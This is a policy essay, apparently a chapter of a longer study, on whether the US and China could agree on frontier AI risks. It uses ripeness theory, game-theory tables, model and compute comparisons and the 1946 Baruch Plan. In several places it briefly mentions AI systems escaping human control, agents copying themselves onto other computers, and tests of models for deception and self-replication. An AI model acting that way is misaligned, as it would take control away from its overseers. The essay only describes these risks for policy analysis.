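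For AI, the wording of the 2015 agreement is at least as instructive as the record of compliance. A theft broke the agreement only if the thief meant to help companies compete, and outsiders could rarely prove that. For example, FireEye found hackers taking navigation technology, which both an army and a manufacturer could use. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016) argued that such an agreement needs a jointly approved method of deciding when one side has broken it. The 2015 agreement had none, and this gap is the subject of Mussington's *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement*. The definition was narrow enough for both leaders to accept, but it depended on a motive. Compliance would be easier to judge under a rule about an event that both sides could observe.

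### Official statements of the risk

American and Chinese officials who agree to discuss "AI safety" may have different subjects in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection against enemies). In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (2026) uses it in both senses, for the risk that AI slips out of human control, the protection of water and power systems, and the national security that some countries supposedly invoke too freely. Other Chinese documents also use the word for political stability, including limits on what chatbots may tell their users.

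Under the Vienna Convention, when a treaty's English and Chinese texts are equally authoritative, each term is presumed to mean the same thing in both. But a duty to report "AI safety incidents" might cover a laboratory accident in English and a wave of forged political videos in Chinese. The American proposal for alerts about threats to national security has a similar difficulty. The safest solution is probably to describe the incidents without using the words "safety" or "security".

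Chinese texts have nonetheless become more specific about accidents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among its risks. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, tested recent models that year in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that none of the models had crossed the lab's red lines. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the lab's results resembled his own company's.

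On November 3, 2026, China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Qing Yuan's essay, published the same month, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay, but Qiushi's website kept that sentence in an extract published on November 27, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

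American statements vary more by speaker. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Bessent, who wants the dialogue to cover testing methods as well as alerts, said in November that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advances, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

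However, *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump publicly called fears about AI a hoax in September. Trump also claimed that Beijing shared his hands-off approach, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Washington summit does not support this. In that account, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity.

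### Five candidate definitions

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering three topics. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) lists them as failures or loss of control of frontier models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by non-state groups using open-source models. Two other possible topics are how quickly AI automates its own development and the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

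| The problem | A rule it suggests | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Test models for help with weapons and cyberattacks before release | Developers whose models refuse dangerous requests less reliably |
| Loss of human control | Warn the other government when a system escapes its developer's computers | The most advanced developers, who would have the most to report |
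| AI in military decisions | Require a person to authorize certain kinds of attack | Armed forces that rely on speed |
| Pace of automated AI research | Test each model before it helps to build the next | The leading country, for now the United States |
| Spread of open-weight models | Do not publish models that have certain dangerous abilities | Chinese companies, and users who cannot pay for closed models |

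Misuse by non-state actors has the widest support as a definition of the problem. Bessent gave it in May as the main reason for talking to China. Qing Yuan writes that criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and that investigators traced the attacks to more than one country. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says such informal talks helped produce a Brookings report this year on a common understanding of risks from non-state actors.

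The qualifier "non-state" excludes what the two governments do themselves, as "commercial" did for hacking in 2015. The American complaint in Geneva about misuse "including by China" was an accusation. The Chinese phrase "misuse and abuse" is not limited to non-state actors, so Beijing could later apply it to American military systems. A common testing standard would also impose an uneven burden, requiring more work from at least some Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

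The two governments have partly switched positions on loss of control. According to Singer, the Americans went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation was more interested in export controls. Now a Party journal describes the danger in starker terms than the American president does. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. Bessent has named escaped AI agents as a shared concern, but Trump has not publicly adopted that view.

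Whether loss of control can support a rule depends on how officials describe it. If an AI agent copies itself onto another company's computers, investigators can date and trace the event. A rule against agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend would be much harder to write, because somebody would have to establish what the goals were. The 2015 agreement had a similar weakness, because it depended on establishing a hacker's motives.

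Both governments already accepted part of the military definition in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Qing Yuan and the Fudan scholars also warn of accidental escalation, caused by an algorithm's error or a malfunction that looks like an attack. Neither country gains from a war that starts this way, so both share the problem, which was never true of commercial hacking. The difficulty is choosing which decisions to cover, as Bessent's differing versions of the Shenzhen understanding showed. The nuclear rule is easier to state because launches are rare and leaders make the decision.

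As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, their abilities may grow faster than people can test them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for slower development, but neither government accepts speed itself as the problem to be solved. Bessent's dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Shanghai AI Lab tests for uncontrolled AI research, and Qing Yuan describes the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion," but does not propose a slower pace either. Under a limit, the United States would give up some of its lead, and China might fear being held permanently in second place.

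A rule on open-weight models would be the easiest of the five to monitor, because releases are public, but it may be among the hardest to accept. *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged American companies to release open models, partly to gain influence abroad. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers defend open weights by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defensive work. Qing Yuan blames criminals who use open-source tools and flaws in widely used open models, but also regrets that distrust between the great powers has held back cooperation on open source. If Washington defined open weights as the problem, Beijing would probably see this as a demand that Chinese companies give up one of their main ways of competing. It would be more promising to treat open weights as part of the problem of misuse and discuss which abilities a developer should test for before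 publishing a model.

### Shared words and different aims

Agreement on a definition might mean little if the two governments want different things from it. In the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking, China's leaders accepted the American wording but not the reason for it. An article in The Cipher Brief argued that none of the explanations for the decline in hacking implied that China had come to see private companies as illegitimate targets. That idea was alien to China's leaders because the state controls the most important parts of the economy.

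The aims differ at least as much on AI. Qing Yuan gives the gap between rich and poor countries as much weight as the danger of losing control of AI, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The essay calls for computing power and training for developing countries and condemns unilateral export controls. It also advises governments to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not list loss of control among them, though it considers that the gravest danger.

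American officials connect the talks with keeping their lead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted in May that there would be any discussions if China were ahead, and wanted to base the rules on American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". The Action Plan described technological dominance as a matter of national security. So Beijing may be using talk of shared risks to argue for access to technology, and Washington to argue for setting the standards. Singer supports talks on extreme risks but warns against trading chips for safety commitments. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip controls out of the New York talks.

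Two governments can agree on a rule even if their aims differ. In 2015 Washington wanted to protect its companies and Beijing wanted a successful state visit, and they still agreed on the same sentence. The risk is that one side loses its reason to comply when circumstances change, as China may have done once the trade war began. This risk is smaller for a narrow rule such as a duty to warn of an escaped agent, because a warning would help the government that receives it whoever is ahead. The risk is much greater for a limit on research, because its value to each side depends on who is ahead. The objection is therefore stronger against broad definitions of the problem than against narrow ones.

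By December 2026 the two governments had partly met this condition. At least some senior officials on both sides described misuse and loss of control as shared problems, but the governments had not narrowed the problem enough to negotiate a text, as they had for the 2015 cyber agreement. The nearest equivalent for AI would be defining a "serious incident", which they had not done. Christopher Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Inside Cybersecurity that it took two years of pressure to get China to negotiate the 2015 agreement, though the final talks lasted only a few weeks.

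## Ripeness: when governments become willing to negotiate

Ripeness theory is the best-known attempt to explain why governments that have long refused to negotiate, as China did over commercial hacking, become willing to do so. Zartman (2000) argued in *Ripeness* that parties settle when they can no longer get what they want by acting alone and trying to do so is hurting them. They then take up proposals that have usually been circulating for a long time. On this view, even a good proposal will fail if it comes too early.

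### What makes a conflict ripe

A conflict is ripe when both parties perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. A stalemate is mutually hurting when neither side can win by escalating and both are suffering, though perhaps unequally and for different reasons. The parties see a way out when each senses that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is also willing to look for one, even if neither has a particular settlement in mind.

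Zartman called ripeness necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin. Without it, the parties won't sincerely search for an agreement, although they may hold talks for other reasons, such as gaining time to rearm. Even when the moment is ripe, somebody has to notice the opportunity and use it, and it may not last long.

A hurting stalemate exists when the leaders on both sides believe they are stuck, however weak the evidence. If one president expects a new weapon to break the enemy's line, there is no hurting stalemate yet, even if any general would judge the two armies to be stuck. Facts matter only when they affect what leaders believe, so a mediator can help by pointing out facts that leaders have ignored. A change of leader can also be enough, because a successor may see a stalemate where the previous leader saw a winnable war.

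To describe the pressure on leaders, Zartman compared the stalemate to a plateau, flat ground that stretches on without relief, and a catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly and predictably get much worse. The catastrophe may lie ahead, or the parties may have just suffered or narrowly avoided it, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A catastrophe gives leaders a deadline or a lesson, but a conflict can be ripe without one.

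### Angola and Namibia, 1987 and 1988

In the 1980s South Africa ruled Namibia, and its army fought in southern Angola against the Angolan government and the Cuban troops supporting it. Chester Crocker, the US assistant secretary of state for Africa from 1981 to 1989, proposed that Cuban troops leave Angola in exchange for South African troops leaving Namibia, which would become independent. The parties resisted the proposal for years.

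Crocker later said the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987, when both sides escalated. Heavy fighting began in southeastern Angola in November. Cuba sent massive reinforcements at the end of the year, but the position at the town of Cuito Cuanavale changed little. Crocker thought the climate unfavourable in December, but by a meeting at the end of January he believed the negotiation was about to change for good. In early May 1988 his team brought Angolan, Cuban and South African representatives together in London. More fighting followed in the southwest, and by late June clashes around Techipa and Calueque had confirmed what Crocker called "a precarious military stalemate". The three governments signed the agreement in December.

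Neither side had been defeated, but each had escalated, watched the other match it, and learned that escalating again would probably bring another damaging stalemate. The terms Crocker had been offering then looked better than before.

The sequence of events does not fit the theory neatly, however. The London meeting took place before the last battles, so the parties were already talking when the fighting confirmed the stalemate. Crocker, as quoted by Zartman, wrote that the stalemate was "both the reflection and the cause" of political decisions, which means those decisions also helped produce it. The Soviet Union, which armed Angola and Cuba, also wanted to reduce its commitments abroad by then, and this might have brought a settlement closer even without the stalemate.

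A clearer case is El Salvador, where rebels launched their largest offensive of the civil war in November 1989. They entered the capital but failed to set off a popular uprising or dislodge the government. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, thought that the rebels learned from the offensive that the population would not rise, and that the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them.

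### From a prisoner's dilemma to chicken

In game theory terms, according to Zartman, a hurting stalemate changes how the parties see their situation, from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. The table below uses Pruitt's numbers for a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or press on with their conflict. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

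| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 12, 12 | 0, 18 |
| A presses on | 18, 0 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A gets 18 by pressing on and 12 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 6 by pressing on and nothing by holding back. A does better by pressing on in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 6 each when they could have had 12 each. Talking won't help much, because each side would still gain by breaking a promise to hold back. Only fear of later retaliation or some other means of enforcement would change that.

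Now suppose the conflict has become so destructive that each side loses a further 12 units when both press on.

| Chicken | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 12, 12 | 0, 18 |
| A presses on | 18, 0 | −6, −6 |

This game is called chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A still does better by pressing on if B holds back. But if A expects B to press on, A now does better by holding back, because 0 is better than −6. With these numbers, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to press on.

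Each side now has a reason to talk, because its best choice depends on what the other will do. If they don't talk, both may press on and get −6. If they tossed a coin to decide who gives way, each would get 9 on average. The loser of the toss would have no reason to go back on the deal, since pressing on would get it −6 instead of 0.

But Chicken also rewards bluffing. A government that convinces its rival that it cannot back down will get a payoff of 18, so a hurting stalemate may well lead to threats before offers. Mutual restraint, which gives each side 12, still needs enforcement because either side could gain by cheating.

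The pain also has to be mutual. If deadlock is worth −6 to A but still 6 to B, B will press on whatever A does and A will give way, which is closer to surrender than to a negotiated settlement.

### Can anyone recognize a ripe moment in advance?

The most damaging criticism of the theory is that it may be circular. An analyst can say that the moment was ripe if talks succeed and that it wasn't if they fail. *Ripeness of Conflict* (Kleiboer 1994) questioned the idea's empirical usefulness and theoretical foundation. Zartman lists Kleiboer among several scholars who criticized the theory for confusing ripeness with its results.

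Zartman replied that ripeness has its own signs, which researchers can look for before they know how a conflict will end. Leaders may say that they are in pain, stuck, or unable to sustain further escalation. Casualty figures and material costs can support those statements. Leaders also often say whether they think the other side would make a deal. The theory holds that serious talks won't begin without a ripe moment, but it does not predict when one will arrive.

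This answers the logical objection, since serious talks between parties who saw no stalemate would prove the theory wrong. It works less well in practice because leaders have good reason to hide their pain, as an opponent may take an interest in talks as a sign of weakness. *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Eric Min, describes a secret message that Fidel Castro sent President Lyndon Johnson in 1964, proposing eventual negotiations and asking Johnson not to mistake his conciliatory attitude for weakness. An outsider who judged Cuba's readiness by Castro's public speeches would have missed his interest in talks. Defenders of the theory can also avoid disproof by dismissing talks that began without a stalemate as not "serious". *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, which examines the theory's six propositions against the Northern Ireland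 peace process, concludes that claims to predict ripe moments are unsustainable, partly because both the theory and the information it requires are subjective.

Another difficulty, which Zartman discusses at length, is that pain can make a party more determined. People often respond to a setback by trying harder, and suffering can make the enemy look worse, which seems to justify further sacrifice. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, the United States assumed that pressure would bring Iran to negotiate. On one reading, Iran's leaders wanted American contrition, so more pressure gave them more reason to refuse.

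Zartman attributes the most stubborn cases to "true believers" and to cultures that honour them, but admits that there is no independent way to identify such cultures. This makes the circularity worse, because a conflict is judged ripe when pain leads to talks, and any case where it doesn't can be explained by calling the party a true believer.

In *Painful Words*, Min (2022) offers an explanation that does not depend on culture. Min compared all the negotiation transcripts from the Korean War with the daily military reports, and argues that negotiators are obstinate during hard and indecisive fighting because they want to signal resolve. Such fighting ought to produce a hurting stalemate. The finding concerns behavior once talks have begun, so it doesn't refute the claim that a stalemate leads parties to negotiate, but it suggests that the stalemate may then keep them from agreeing.

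In *The Costs of Conversation*, Mastro argues that a state at war becomes open to talks only when it thinks it has shown enough strength to avoid looking weak and that its enemy has little capacity to escalate in response. The main cases include China's decisions in the Korean War and in its 1962 war with India. Mastro's argument can explain why a government that is suffering and sees no route to victory still refuses to talk.

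### Readiness, one government at a time

The social psychologist Dean Pruitt kept the main elements of ripeness in his readiness theory but measured them separately for each party. A party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism about reaching an agreement. Motivation grows when a party sees that it isn't winning, and grows further if it thinks it is losing or finds the costs and risks intolerable. Pressure from powerful outsiders can also increase readiness, and strong enough pressure can push even pessimistic parties into talks.

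Treating readiness as a matter of degree lets an analyst recognize that one government may be eager while the other is barely interested, and ask what would move the reluctant one. Pruitt also argues that a party needs less readiness to enter exploratory prenegotiation than to enter formal negotiations, which would explain why governments that are far from ready for a treaty still agree to exploratory talks. Optimism without motivation can backfire, because a party that does not want to end the conflict may take its opponent's conciliatory gesture as a sign of weakness and press harder.

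Governments are also internally divided. Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, describes a conflict as ripe to the extent that a "central coalition" of people ready to negotiate extends across both sides. The better organized or armed one side's extremists are, the broader the coalition on that side must be to win them over or keep them from wrecking the talks.

These refinements make the theory harder to disprove. Zartman's version holds that no serious talks can begin unless both conditions are present. Readiness theory predicts only that talks become more likely as readiness rises, and there is no agreed scale for measuring readiness. *Readiness Theory* (2021) applies the theory to the mediated negotiations over Aceh (Indonesia) and Sudan, but both ended in agreement in 2005, so they cannot show how often equally ready parties failed to agree. Like ripeness theory, readiness theory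 is better at explaining past peace processes than at predicting new ones.

### Gains in place of pain

If only a painful deadlock makes leaders negotiate, diplomacy to prevent conflicts is unlikely to work, and a mediator may have to make a conflict worse before it can improve. Zartman acknowledged this uncomfortable implication and described an alternative, the mutually enticing opportunity, in which the parties negotiate because they see a chance to gain. The Middle East peace process that opened in Madrid in the early 1990s is one of the few examples. Neighbours who settle a border dispute so that they can develop the area together may be another.

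Attraction rarely starts talks. Zartman cites prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A leader may therefore take much greater risks to avoid losing a province than to gain one. But attraction becomes essential once talks are under way. Pain can bring parties to the table, but they are likely to stop at a ceasefire unless they come to see a negotiated future they prefer to the conflict. Armenia and Azerbaijan stopped at a ceasefire over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1994, and they fought another full-scale war over the territory in 2020.

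Pruitt also distinguishes positive interdependence, in which each party needs the other's active help, from negative interdependence, in which each can offer only to stop doing harm. By the late 1980s, white leaders in South Africa needed the African National Congress (ANC) to calm the townships and persuade foreign governments to lift sanctions, while the ANC needed white cooperation to gain political equality. In Northern Ireland, the British government needed the Irish Republican Army only to stop its attacks. Preliminary contacts were friendlier and quicker in South Africa than in Northern Ireland.

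An experiment that Pruitt ran with pairs of students suggests that how people see their interdependence also matters. The students played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly for money, with the payoffs described in different ways. Most choices were cooperative when the cooperative choice was described as giving the other player 12 and the chooser nothing, but most were selfish when the selfish choice was described as giving the chooser 12 and taking 6 from the other player. The combined payoffs were the same in both versions and matched the first table above. The result fits Zartman's view that perceptions can matter more than the underlying facts, although students playing for small sums are very different from heads of government.

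### Counting the days without talks

Case studies usually start with negotiations that took place, so they reveal little about stalemates that never led to talks. Statistical studies can include those as well. Kalin and Abduljaber (2020) combined five datasets on civil conflicts from 1989 to 2008 and counted every attempt to negotiate, successful or not. Military stalemate and rebel control of territory seemed to be important in opening talks, which supports Zartman. Besides the war's toll, the parties worried about looking weak to their own supporters and about whether the other side was a legitimate and reliable partner.

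Civil wars are an imperfect guide to relations between great powers. Min (2025), in *Fighting to Talk*, tracked 92 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003, recording whether each war on a given day was being fought without talks, had talks under way, or had ended. Min then estimated how the chance of moving between these stages varied with battle results over the previous 60 days, controlling for factors such as the stakes, relative strength, alliances and, after 1945, nuclear weapons. The key measure was imbalance, or how clearly recent battles had favoured one side.

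| | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| War-days with negotiations | 11% | 28% |
| Negotiations brought about by outsiders | 23% | 67% |
| Change in the rate at which talks begin, per unit of imbalance | +15% | +9%, not statistically significant |
| Change in the rate at which talks produce a settlement, per unit of imbalance | +27% | more than +120% |

Talks were more likely to end a war when one side had clearly been winning recent battles than when the fighting was even, which counts against any simple rule that deadlock must come first. Min argues that this is because a clear trend gives both sides similar expectations about how the war will go. Zartman might answer that stalemate can also be dynamic, with the stronger side starting to weaken and the weaker one gaining strength, and that a run of victories could be part of this shift. The battle data can't resolve this because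 they don't record what leaders believed. But the results are easier to reconcile with the broader idea that governments settle once they learn that more fighting is unlikely to improve the terms.

Outside pressure produced more talks, but those talks did less to end wars. Negotiations that the warring states began themselves raised the chance of the war ending by a factor of 11.8, compared with about 2.8 for those that outsiders arranged. Outsiders also had less influence on major powers, arranging only 20 percent of negotiations in wars that involved one, compared with 59 percent in wars between minor powers. Other countries are therefore unlikely to make up for a lack of motivation in Washington or Beijing.

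Ghosn (2010), in *Getting to the Table and Getting to Yes*, analysed states' decisions to negotiate separately from their success in reaching agreement, and found that the conditions that bring states to the table may not be the ones that make an agreement possible. A theory of ripeness explains only why states start negotiating.

### A race without a battlefield

The theory only partly fits competition over AI. In a war, both sides lose lives and money every day they fight. In a technological race, continuing also brings profits, scientific discoveries and military advantages, so it may feel like success until an accident happens. Both sides' payoffs from continuing could therefore stay well above zero, which would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma. Battles also show both sides at the same time which is stronger, whereas AI developers keep some of their best systems private, so two governments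 could disagree about who is winning for much longer than two armies could.

The closest precedent in Zartman's chapter is South Africa, where the government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they expected a catastrophe, not because of past casualties. But white South Africans had already experienced strikes, township revolts and a financial crisis brought on by sanctions. Zartman also noted that few if any scholars had studied early settlements based on long-range calculation. Ripeness theory is therefore least tested on the kind of settlement that an agreement on frontier AI would be if governments reached it before any disaster.

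The type of catastrophe also affects the incentives. In the chicken table, the extra loss occurs only when both sides press on, which would fit a danger that comes from mutual haste or a military crisis. But an AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries even if only one were racing. Suppose, for example, that in the original prisoner's dilemma the danger lowers each country's expected payoff by 7 units whenever at least one of them presses on.

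| Shared danger | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 12, 12 | −7, 11 |
| A presses on | 11, −7 | −1, −1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A expects B to hold back, A prefers to hold back too, because 12 is better than 11. If A expects B to press on, A will press on too, because −1 is better than −7. Fear alone would not make either country give way, since stopping on its own would not protect it. But an agreement would be easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, provided that each country could be confident of what the other was doing. This depends on how large leaders believe the danger to be. With these numbers, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma if they thought the danger cost them less than 6 units.

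It would be reckless to ripen such a conflict by making it more painful, as a mediator in a war might. But officials can show leaders the evidence of danger that already exists, and they can work out terms before anyone is ready to accept them. Crocker, whom Zartman quotes, insisted that a lack of ripeness "does not tell us to walk away and do nothing". He had been promoting the same basic exchange over Angola and Namibia since the early 1980s, so it was available when the fighting reached a stalemate.

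## Stalemate: does either government think it can win the AI race?

The parties to the war in Angola took up Crocker's terms once they doubted that another escalation would pay. That doubt is half of a mutually hurting stalemate, and it can exist whether or not the deadlock is painful. For frontier AI, it would mean that leaders in both Washington and Beijing thought racing harder would win them nothing lasting. Many people in Washington think the opposite, and their argument runs roughly like this:

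1. The United States and China are racing toward the same goal.
2. The country that gets there first will win something very valuable.
3. It will be able to keep what it has won.
4. A government that expects to win will not negotiate away its lead.

If all four claims are true, the United States has no reason to accept binding limits while it is ahead, and China has reason to wait if it expects to catch up. Even a false claim can block negotiations if leaders believe it.

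### One race or several

Trump seems to accept the first two claims. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," he said in July 2026, according to Asia Times. The theory behind such remarks is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. A small lead could grow that large if AI systems did AI research, because the country with the best systems would then improve them fastest.

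The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how this view spread among American officials and think tanks, and calls its timing and implications speculative. There are also practical reasons to doubt it. An army has to buy new systems, test them and train people to use them, which could take longer than a rival needs to catch up. China would also still have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to see how better software alone would stop it from retaliating. A decisive advantage is still possible, but these obstacles make it less likely that a lead of a few months would produce one.

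Chinese officials and businesspeople often describe a different contest. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's advantage lay in having more factories and more uses for AI, and that the real winners would be the companies that install it. The German broadcaster DW says Chinese firms have taken "a very different path", with open models built on good-enough technology. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this approach partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on the industry.

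Chinese companies that can't buy enough chips have an obvious reason to say that building the biggest models isn't their goal. But some are still trying to build very big ones. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). So the US and China are probably competing partly in the same race. If China cared only about AI adoption, it would lose little from a cap on frontier training and might propose one.

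There is little public evidence of whether Beijing thinks it can win. In January, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations. In July, a commentary in Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, argued that Washington no longer expected to knock China out with one blow and was trying to prolong its advantage. This is what the newspaper wants readers to think, and may not be what Xi thinks. But it suggests confidence that China can't be beaten, and a government with that outlook isn't in a stalemate, because it may still see something to gain by carrying on.

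### How large the lead is, and how long it could last

The most careful public measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

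*p* = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the same scale, the odds that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were about twelve times higher than DeepSeek's.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is probably better, because CAISI included tests that developers had not seen and chose its set before it knew the results, although an American agency is not a neutral judge. Other estimates are close to CAISI's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of seven months, and Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

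China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such a small difference can be consistent with a lag of several months, because when models approach a test's maximum score, months of progress may add only a few points. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were 96 and 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, but 78 and 44 percent on a private software test. The gap also varies by skill. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks. None of these comparisons include models that the companies have not released.

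The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Wang puts its capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at about nine times. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The spending gap is also wide. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

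Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard chip from 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images, then used the count to estimate how much power the chips inside could draw and how many chips there were.

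Huawei's chips are improving, but the company is still far behind Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power would be roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to wire thousands of chips into a single system and, from 2030, to stack their circuits vertically, but Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. A shortage of fast memory also limits its production. Epoch AI's longer report estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

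The United States leads China in both AI models and computing power, but the two leads support different conclusions about whether the winner of the race could keep its advantage. A lead in models is easy to lose, because a rival can steal a model's weights or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". A lead in computing power is more durable, because it depends on factories and machines that take years to build.

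Distillation also makes the eight-month figure hard to interpret. In *How many months are Chinese models behind*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers could do with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain from American models and smuggled hardware. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, it would slow when American progress did. There is some evidence of this dependence. The Business Times reported in November that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's flagship. It also reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to foreign computing power, which new American chip rules restrict. Such delays may persuade officials in Washington that they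 can win by pressing harder, which would make a stalemate less likely.

### A monopoly that bought no agreement

The fourth claim, that a leader won't negotiate away its lead, had an early test in 1946. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission that January. In March a group advising the State Department, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The group didn't trust inspection alone, because a government that ran its own plants could divert material without anyone noticing. Under the proposal, no government could legally run such a plant, so finding a government running one would prove a violation.

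President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. Under the Baruch Plan, presented on June 14, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. On July 1, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb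 in August 1949.

The United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs, so a leader will not always refuse to do so. The American and Soviet governments disagreed mainly about the order of the steps, and each proposed the order that would leave it safer if the other broke its word. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped Soviet research while American bombs still existed. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their only advantage before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

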